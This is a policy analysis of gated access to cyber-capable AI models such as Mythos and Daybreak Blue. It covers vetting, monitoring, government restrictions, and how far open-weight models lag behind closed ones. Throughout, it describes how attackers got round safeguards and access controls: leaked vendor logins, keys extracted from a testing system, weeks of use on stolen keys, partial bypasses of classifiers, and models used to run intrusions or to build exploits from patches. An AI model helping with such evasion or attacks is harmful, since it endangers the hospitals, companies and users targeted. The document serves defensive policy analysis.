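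Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access, but hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor and had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, described the investigation as still under way. The screenshots and demonstration make the report credible, though Anthropic's statement did not confirm it.

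The group apparently didn't have to fool anyone vetting Glasswing partners. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blames Anthropic's reliance on vendors' environments, instead of technical controls, to keep people out. That criticism seems fair if the address and a contractor's login were enough to get in. Tying each login to a named person, an approved device and a particular model would have made guessing the address much less useful.

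Criminals have tried similar routes. GTG-50020, the extortionist with the stored accounts, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models. He then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He said he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and he tried more than a dozen ways to get it. Anthropic says every attempt failed and that the keys he stole came from customers' systems, not its own.

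The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it is 87%. Large banks presumably do better than small contractors, but a developer that admits many organisations should expect some of them to leak access.

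Organisations can also deliberately pass a capability on to others. A security firm might let its customers send prompts to the model, or an employee might copy exploits the model wrote into a tool that the firm sells. Anthropic could remove such a firm under its rules on serving customers, but only if it found out.

Fortra screens buyers of Cobalt Strike, a program that red teams use to imitate an intruder inside a network, but criminals still got hold of older copies, altered them to run without a licence and passed them around. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, obtained a US court order to disrupt servers running such copies. Microsoft said ransomware associated with them had hit health care organisations in more than 68 attacks across more than 19 countries.

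Screening buyers had done nothing about the copies of Cobalt Strike that criminals already had. Reducing the use of those copies took court orders and an international police operation. In June 2024, according to Europol, investigators reported 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of the software, and service providers took down 593 of them within a week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

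A hosted model is easier to control than Cobalt Strike because its users never receive a copy. If a contractor's login leaks, Anthropic can cancel it the same day. The Cobalt Strike precedent would apply much more closely to stolen weights, or to exploits a model has already written, which anyone can copy.

### Whether monitoring catches misuse in time

OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim that vetting will catch everyone. They describe it as only the first check, after which they monitor use and can revoke access. Anthropic also retains data in most cases.

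Monitoring does find attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after identifying them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The figure doesn't show how many attackers Anthropic missed or how many of the 832 accounts had already been used to cause damage.

Even if identity checks let some attackers in, they should make it harder for those attackers to return after a ban. Ordinary accounts are easy to replace with a new email address and payment card. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A testing firm that lost Red Team Access would need another company with its own history and evidence to get back in.

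Stopping harm is harder because the developer has to act before the attack succeeds. Judging by the cases Anthropic has published, there can be little time to do so.

| Attackers | Speed of the attack | How long they kept access to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | One to four hours from first scan to a foothold, in Anthropic's example | Not given; Anthropic banned accounts over ten days after detection |
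| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About three hours from a stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| GTG-50029 | Not given | A month on stolen keys |

The attackers kept their access for days or weeks, long enough to complete attacks that took hours. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 only because the activity went on for so long, and by then some of the intrusions had succeeded. In another example Anthropic gave from that campaign, Claude took two to six hours to get into a database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value. A person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

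None of these attackers is known to have held a verified account. Verification could make detection easier, because Anthropic would know what work a firm had described in its application and could investigate if a firm that tests hospitals began scanning a foreign ministry. But it could also make detection harder, because scanning and exploitation wouldn't look suspicious by themselves. The safeguards for Red Team Access blocked none of Anthropic's simulated attacks, so automatic blocks at that tier are unlikely to give investigators much extra time. Investigators also have less data to examine when a customer is exempt from data retention.

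Revoking an attacker's access stops new requests, but he can still use an exploit he has already received for the hospital's server. GTG-1002 seems to have given other teams its access to some victims' networks, and those teams could have carried on without Claude. The victims still had to find and remove the intruders.

Monitoring is more useful against a long campaign. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets and broke into only a handful, so the bans may have protected some of the others. Monitoring is least useful against someone who needs one exploit for one target and has followed the rules until then. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how common each situation is. It would be more informative to know how long the developer took to respond after an attacker's first harmful request, and what the attacker had achieved by then.

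A developer could gain time by holding the riskiest requests until a person approves them. The reviewer could ask for proof of the target owner's permission. This would work best for rare actions, such as running a new exploit against a live system. But a tester who has access to the hospital's network for only one week would spend part of that week waiting, and an incident responder might not be able to wait at all.

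## Which defenders are left out, and who decides

Each rule that makes verified access harder to obtain dishonestly also excludes some honest defenders. A rule against individual applicants, for example, excludes a researcher who has reported flaws responsibly for ten years along with a criminal using a stolen passport. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write these rules themselves, but for a few weeks in June 2026 the US government decided who could use their newest models.

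### Honest applicants who don't qualify

A researcher who works alone can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, no matter how good her record is. Claude therefore won't write her an exploit that might persuade a skeptical software maker to fix a flaw. Anthropic has some reason for this rule, because the company relies on controls that only an employer can provide, such as background checks on staff. But working in the security industry doesn't guarantee honesty, as the Florida ransomware case showed. The rule may change, since Help Net Security describes individuals as "currently" ineligible.

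Beginners may not even get Defense Access. CNA reports that the tier is open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, and a student who has never found a vulnerability has no such record. She can still use the public models to look for flaws in her own source code, but their safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

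OpenAI has reduced what it offers individuals. It told members that people with personal accounts would lose Daybreak Blue on the API from 20 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Their API keys would still work, but the model would go back to its usual refusals. They could still use Blue by signing in to Codex, but researchers value the API because their own programs can use it, for instance to check thousands of files overnight. To keep Blue on the API, they would have to move to a business account.

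A small firm may find it harder to qualify because it is new, even if its staff are experienced. For example, two testers who opened a company six months ago can't meet Anthropic's one-year rule for Red Team Access, so their company needs stronger evidence, such as an accreditation. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that someone will repurpose the capabilities or pass them on.

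Open-source maintainers can join both programmes, so their main obstacles are money and time. Anthropic's Pro plan, which an individual might buy, doesn't include Mythos 5.1, so a maintainer on that plan has to pay for it with extra credits. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance contracts and leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". It gives no figures, but Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws supports the argument.

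Anyone who applies to Anthropic as an individual also needs an original, physical photo ID issued by a government, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but refuses scans, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs. A researcher who has lost her only photo card may therefore have to wait for the replacement. People who fail verification can try again, then ask Anthropic to review their case. Neither option will help a 17-year-old who maintains a popular library, because both companies exclude under-18s.

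An applicant can do even less about the country it operates in. Anthropic considers the laws there, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and the risk that a government will force the organisation to hand over its access. For example, it may reject a hospital group because the country's security service can demand any company's passwords, even if everyone at the hospitals is honest.

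Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, so foreign organisations that want this tier, such as a European grid operator that wants to test its own control systems, also depend on that government. Glasswing partners did not need this review for the models they already used. In June Anthropic said it intended to include overseas organisations in future expansions of Glasswing, and it now says it is working with the US government to make more of them eligible.

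Excluded defenders can turn to open models, as Hugging Face did. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, regards this as a loss for the United States, because defenders then apply what they learn during an attack to using somebody else's technology. He complains that access rules bind only defenders, who have to get through authorisation, procurement and audits, while attackers use stolen accounts or foreign software. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in looser rules. He also concedes that verified access doesn't remove the danger, because an intruder can steal a defender's login.

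### Two complaints about Daybreak Blue

Max Justicz, the hobbyist who found the severe Ubuntu flaw, told Fernholz that he had personally spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits. He also thought OpenAI had recently weakened Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities.

This is one user's impression, and Fernholz reports no measurement and no reply from OpenAI about it. It is plausible, because OpenAI can change the safeguards on a hosted model at any time and users can't easily check. OpenAI said it wanted to "dramatically expand Daybreak" to organisations of every size, independent researchers and maintainers. In November it gave the number of participants only as "thousands".

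Justicz had joined with a photo of his driving licence. Such a light check may explain why OpenAI would limit what the people it admits can do with the model. Hobbyists who want a less restricted Blue may have to accept a stricter check, which some of them would fail.

The other complaint is about OpenAI training on members' data. In late October the company told members by email that from 29 November it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had turned training off. Individual members had good reason to think this couldn't happen, because to join they had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which automatically switches off training on their data. Business and enterprise customers were exempt, so the change affected only individual users, who have the least bargaining power.

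OpenAI said it wanted the data to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Records of real defensive work would probably help, since classifiers often mistake such work for an attack. But the same records can contain a client's code or an unrepaired flaw, which a model might memorise in training and later reveal to a stranger. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 showed that models do memorise code, though they are much less likely to memorise a single session than open-source code that appears widely online. A more ordinary risk is that an employee reads the session or someone steals it. According to Infobae, OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out unrepaired flaws, how long it would keep the sessions, or whether people would review them.

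Members also had in mind a recent case involving two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The two had uploaded drafts on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to Codex, and soon afterwards OpenAI presented its own proof. OpenAI denied having trained on their drafts, but outsiders can't verify that. A security researcher who uploaded an unreported zero-day would also be unable to check whether the developer had trained on it.

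OpenAI promised a way to opt out only after the protests, in a second email (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*). At the end of October it had not said how the opt-out would work or when it would start, and some specialists were saying online that they would leave the programme. An opt-out would answer most of the complaint if members can use it before the training begins.

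### Monitoring and clients' secrets

Developers want to store users' requests to catch misuse, which can create a confidentiality problem for security firms even if the developers never train on the data. A penetration tester's contract usually forbids her to share what she learns about a client. If the client is a hospital, her requests to a model may include a map of its network, working passwords and a list of unrepaired flaws.

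An AI developer can't just check each request and then delete it, because attackers split their work into requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as a reason for the 30-day retention that began with Fable 5. But a hospital's secrets could also leak from the retained records.

Anthropic at first dealt with the conflict by making organisations with zero data retention ineligible for verified access, according to its application form, *Cyber Use Case*. Firms that had made the strictest promises to their clients therefore got the least help from Claude.

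Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September, is meant to remove that choice. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities or the use of a stolen login. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

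Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large banks and law firms, many of which must follow rules on who may see certain information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says these customers had objected only to outsiders doing the review, not to review itself. Security firms have a similar problem. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to the technology news site The Stack.

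Letting customers investigate themselves works well when a thief has stolen an honest firm's login, because the firm wants to know about the theft. But if the firm is a front for a ransomware gang, the warning would go to the gang itself. Anthropic would then need its automated systems to block the work without waiting for the customer. This risk makes the initial vetting of customers more important.

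Small firms may also wait longest for the system, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. It was still not generally available when Anthropic updated the programme's rules. In the meantime, a two-person testing firm without a retention exemption had to either ask each client to accept the 30 days of storage or do the job without the model.

### Money and access for public agencies

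Both companies subsidise defenders, though part of the subsidy is use of the companies' own models. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund provides $35 million in credits for open-source work. Anthropic wants it to pay for patching, for automated scanning and repair that other projects can copy, and for attempts to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. It planned to begin with a few large grants.

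If Anthropic divided the fund evenly among the 680 projects to which it had reported flaws by November, each would get about $51,000 of model use. That would buy a lot of scanning, but volunteers can't use credits as income, so the credits don't give them more time to review patches. The $4 million that Anthropic donated directly to open-source security groups is more useful for that, but it is about a ninth the size of the fund.

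OpenAI's initiative is far larger, at $1 billion. Fernholz describes it as support for security professionals in the Daybreak programme who work on critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid or water systems. He doesn't say how much of it is cash. If most of it is free use of OpenAI's models, it will cost the company less than $1 billion and have the same limits as Anthropic's credits. It also doesn't help anyone who fails the check, because it goes to people OpenAI has already admitted.

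Excluded maintainers may gain more from work that OpenAI does for them. Eric Wallace, a researcher at the company, said it was now devoting a significant amount of its best computing power to finding and patching open-source flaws for free. Fernholz reports that OpenAI spent about $6 million on a famous problem in fluid dynamics, five times what it spent on its Linux kernel search.

Public agencies have gotten access more easily. OpenAI supplies its cyber models to NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. NATO and ENISA have also reportedly been in Glasswing since June. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. NATO's use has reached 300 billion tokens in a month.

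OpenAI chose which results to publicise, but outsiders can check several of them. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all four are public. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, also describe a review of 27 software projects that used OpenAI models and other tools. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, a much higher rate than Daniel Stenberg saw in the reports Anthropic sent him about curl. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, found six flaws in MikroTik's router software and confirmed that the company's fixes stopped attacks CERT Polska had already seen.

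An agency can help organisations that would never qualify for a programme. A small Polish clinic with a MikroTik router only has to install the fix, and so does a clinic anywhere else. But the agency decides what to examine, and will naturally start with software that matters in its own country. Every country OpenAI names is a NATO member or, in Ukraine's case, a partner that NATO supports. Defenders in other countries benefit only when a patch happens to cover software they use.

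### How the US government chose the users in June 2026

The government's role in these decisions grew quickly in June. On June 2, hours after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop called "scaled-back". The order established a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation was voluntary, and the framework was still unfinished in late June, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

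Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on national security. According to Ondrejka, it committed the government to giving its national security staff the most capable models "without delay". At the same time, officials were working out how to slow access for other users.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The Trump administration then barred foreign nationals from using either model, which O'Brien describes as an effective ban by the Commerce Department. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone, including Americans, on 12 June, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

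Executives and officials negotiated over the following two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 24 June about his company's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use Sol. There were about 20 of them, and OpenAI didn't name any.

Hours later Anthropic announced that the government had allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable stayed offline until 1 July, although it is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared most about who used a model, since they could approve a short list of organisations but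 not the whole public. OpenAI gave Sol a wider release in July.

OpenAI complied but objected to the government picking the customers. It said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", and called the restriction a temporary step towards a wider release. OpenAI wanted a phased release anyway. It said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, but that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

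The government said it was concerned that a model like Mythos could help hackers threaten critical networks, as Anthropic had warned in the spring. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought that Amodei had frightened people, but that there was some truth in his claim.

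Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and an executive at the AI security company Corridor, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. His point is strong as long as Fable's safeguards hold. Anyone who got past them would have Mythos 5, and AISI had already made some progress towards that. That possibility justified more testing. It is harder to see why it justified a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could use a bypass just as well.

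### Company, government or independent body

The case for leaving the decision to the developer is mainly practical. OpenAI knows what its model can do, sees how customers use it and can close an account within minutes. It can also change a bad rule quickly, as it did when members protested about their data.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from the customers they approve, and both sell security products, so either could be asked to approve a competitor. They also have an incentive to be cautious about small applicants. If Anthropic approves a gang that then attacks a hospital, it faces bad publicity and perhaps another government ban, whereas wrongly rejecting a two-person testing firm loses it very little revenue and attracts hardly any notice.

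A good appeal process would correct some of these errors, but neither company offers an independent one. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed check. Anthropic lets rejected firms reapply, and users with banned accounts can submit a form to its safeguards team.

A government can use intelligence that no AI company has about spies and criminal groups. It could also apply the same rules to every developer within its borders, so a customer rejected by one company couldn't simply go to a less careful one. And citizens can vote a government out or challenge it in court, which they can't do to a company's vetting team.

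Little of that accountability was visible in June. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Outsiders couldn't judge whether the choices were fair because OpenAI's approved customers were unnamed, and a rejected hospital wouldn't have known what to change to get access.

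The government also had its own interests. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. Trump had suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies. Nothing in O'Brien's report shows that the dispute or the ownership idea influenced the June restrictions, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to accept limits. But a published standard would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that they did. Foreign defenders have a further reason to worry because they can't vote in American elections.

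An independent body could avoid some of these conflicts because it would have nothing to sell to the applicants it approved. Anthropic has suggested one for projects like Glasswing, and Aspen Digital has proposed public eligibility rules that such a body could apply. It could check a testing firm once and let every developer rely on the result, which would save small firms a lot of paperwork. It could also hear appeals from researchers in countries that a developer's staff know little about.

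The body would have weaknesses too. It wouldn't see what users do with a model after approval, so developers would still have to monitor them. A front company that fooled it would get into several developers' programmes at once. Somebody would have to pay for it, and if OpenAI and Anthropic did, applicants might doubt its independence. It couldn't override export controls, so a US ban on foreign nationals would apply to it as it did to Anthropic.

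Developers, governments and an outside panel can share the work. Developers are best placed to monitor use and cut off attackers, and governments are best placed to supply intelligence and enforce bans that have a legal basis. Neither needs the final say on whether a little-known software maker is a genuine defender. The panel could review those rejections by a deadline and give written reasons, and the companies could set it up without waiting for legislation. The engineer at the document server's maker would then at least learn why she was turned down, and could appeal to people with no commercial stake in the decision.

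## How long a restriction lasts once others release similar models

Restricting access to one model doesn't limit access to similar models from other developers. Anthropic can refuse Mythos 5 to a ransomware gang, but it can't stop Z.ai, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek from publishing an equally capable model, which the gang could then use without Anthropic's approval. The value of a restriction therefore depends on what defenders can do before an equivalent model becomes freely available.

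Some defenders get much less time than others. The first Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview almost five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and the partners who joined in June had less than three months. Security teams that first got a Mythos model in October had no head start, although Anthropic had a stronger Mythos model to offer by then.

### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

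Researchers usually give open and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model that an open one matches, and count the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. For open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

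The shorter estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, which test separate skills such as breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of them suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and eight usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

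The longer estimate comes from simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly finished, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

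CAISI combines results from several cyber tests using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its overall capabilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so it was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

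Models a few months apart in age can still differ greatly in ability. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview, which was two months older, at 57.2%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the next open model, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is very uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. In September CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind.

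Two other research groups found slightly longer gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many cyber benchmarks. The best open model on the index, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research rated 291 tasks by how long they take a person. The Decoder reports that open models trailed by about 5.7 months on this measure. The length of task the best models could handle had been doubling in about the same time, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best models could.

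| Measurement | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI, September assessment | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research, tasks rated by length | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| Barry, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

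The gap in months between open and closed models depends on when the closed models came out. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April. If an open model released in August scored just below Mythos Preview, its nearest match might be a closed model from February, a gap of six months. With a slightly higher score, it would match Mythos Preview and the gap would be four months. This may explain why CAISI and Barry disagree about GLM-5.3. Counting back from August, CAISI's estimate gives a date in April, while Barry's gives January or February.

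Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Testing every model on a small budget may therefore greatly underestimate some of them. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

The gap between open and closed models in 2026 is also hard to compare with the gap in 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. An old test can't show how far apart the best open and closed models are once both solve nearly every task in it.

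Some apparent catching up may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission from American ones perform comparably only "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. If distillation does matter, restricting a model might lengthen its lead by keeping competitors from training on its answers.

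None of these measurements shows what someone with an ordinary account can get from a model. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to find out what the models could do, but a criminal with an ordinary account would face them. Fable would refuse to write an exploit, whereas GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeds in writing one, so the best model available to a criminal for this work may already be an open one.

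The measurements don't predict the next gap either. AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Anthropic's forecast and what followed

When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing on 2 June, it predicted that within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

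On one measure, an open model, GLM-5.3, roughly matched Mythos Preview in less than three months. In the ExploitBench results that Kumari reported, it wrote complete exploits almost as often. The partial-credit scores are also similar, at 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's test and 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's, although the two organisations ran the benchmark separately. But Anthropic already had a better model, Mythos 5, which came out in June and scored 78.0% according to eWeek.

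ExploitBench covers only part of an attack, because an intruder also has to find a way into a network, move between machines and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 did much worse at these tasks, completing three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate tests. According to Help Net Security, Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so GLM-5.3 may have been as much as eight months behind on whole attacks.

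The difference was smaller in a November test, in which the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. If Vals weighted the scenarios equally, DeepSeek did slightly better in the easier one.

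the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* calls the OpenAI model the company's most advanced for cyber work. That is probably wrong, since OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for a smaller group, and the gap to OpenAI's best model is likely to be wider than Vals measured.

Closed models have also kept improving. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended cyber range with a planted route for attackers. By December, two versions of Astra had solved the much harder Zero Energy. AISI has announced Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody outside AISI knows how an open model would do on it.

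One open model therefore matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits sooner than Anthropic had forecast. It is too early to judge the claim about "many" companies, because the forecast period began only in December.

### What defenders can fix during a head start

A short calculation shows how much a head start might achieve. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose defenders find a share p of the flaws in some software as soon as they get the model, and that half of the remaining found flaws get fixed every h months. After L months, the share of found flaws still open is 2^(−L/h). The share of all flaws still open, including those nobody found, is:

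1 − p(1 − 2^(−L/h))

Suppose defenders find half of all flaws (p = 0.5) and have five months to fix them before others release similar models (L = 5). If the number of found flaws still unfixed halves every two months (h = 2), defenders fix 82% of the flaws they found, or 41% of the total, and 59% remain open. If it halves every six months (h = 6), they fix only 44% of what they found, and 78% of all flaws remain open.

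| Head start | Still open if h = 6 months | Still open if h = 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 78% | 59% |
| 10 months | 66% | 52% |
| 15 months | 59% | 50% |

Defenders who take six months to fix half of the flaws they have found need 15 months to fix the same share that the faster group fixes in five. Fixing flaws three times as fast has the same effect as tripling the head start, because the result depends on the head start (L) divided by the time taken to fix half of the flaws found (h). Neither change can bring the share of flaws still open below 50% in this example, because defenders never found half of the flaws. If they found 80%, 34% of all flaws would remain open after five months at the faster rate and 65% at the slower rate.

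The value of p depends on who has scanned the software. Attackers with an equivalent model will probably find many of the same flaws that defenders found, so p may be high for the flaws that matter most in a well-scanned program such as Firefox. No Glasswing partner has checked the hospital's document server, so p is zero there and a longer head start makes no difference.

The open-source reports from Glasswing suggest that h can be long. Even a generous reading of Anthropic's patch counts gives an h of about seven months, and the count includes patches that users haven't installed. The real position is worse still because defenders find flaws gradually, which leaves less than L months to fix many of them, and because programmers keep adding new flaws.

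### The shorter race after each patch

Publishing a fix gives attackers information about the flaw, so defenders have only days to install it. In tests Anthropic described in June, Mythos Preview worked from 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code, and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours. Anthropic says a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed devices, and forced restarts come only on day 11.

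By October an open model could build a similar attack on Firefox. Mozilla publishes changes to the browser's code before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given access to these changes, built an attack using about $1,000 of computing. The attack only required the victim to load a web page, and it let the attacker read any file on the victim's computer.

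The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours each time. To escape the browser's sandbox, it rediscovered an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome and failed.

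For attacks like these, restricting Mythos can only delay criminals from getting the tool. After that, users are safe if they get the patch before an attacker finishes the exploit, and finishing the exploit may take less than a day.

### Is a restriction futile if it lasts only months?

Some people conclude from the narrow gap that restricting a model is pointless. Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

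Lambert soon became less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) responds to "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in GitLab, a platform for software developers. He still largely defends his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and says "fine" undersells the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

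A quiet September is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Glasswing partners had spent nearly five months fixing their software, and Mozilla alone had repaired hundreds of flaws. If Mythos had been released openly in April, all of those flaws would still have been unrepaired. Black October is ambiguous too, because a disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, and that person is often a defender.

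Some evidence suggests that partners used the time. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper that compares 13 American companies with early access to Mythos Preview and 267 Chinese technology companies without it. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China, which are probably a better match. Anthropic chose which companies got access, so they may have been improving anyway. The paper also counts disclosures rather than repairs.

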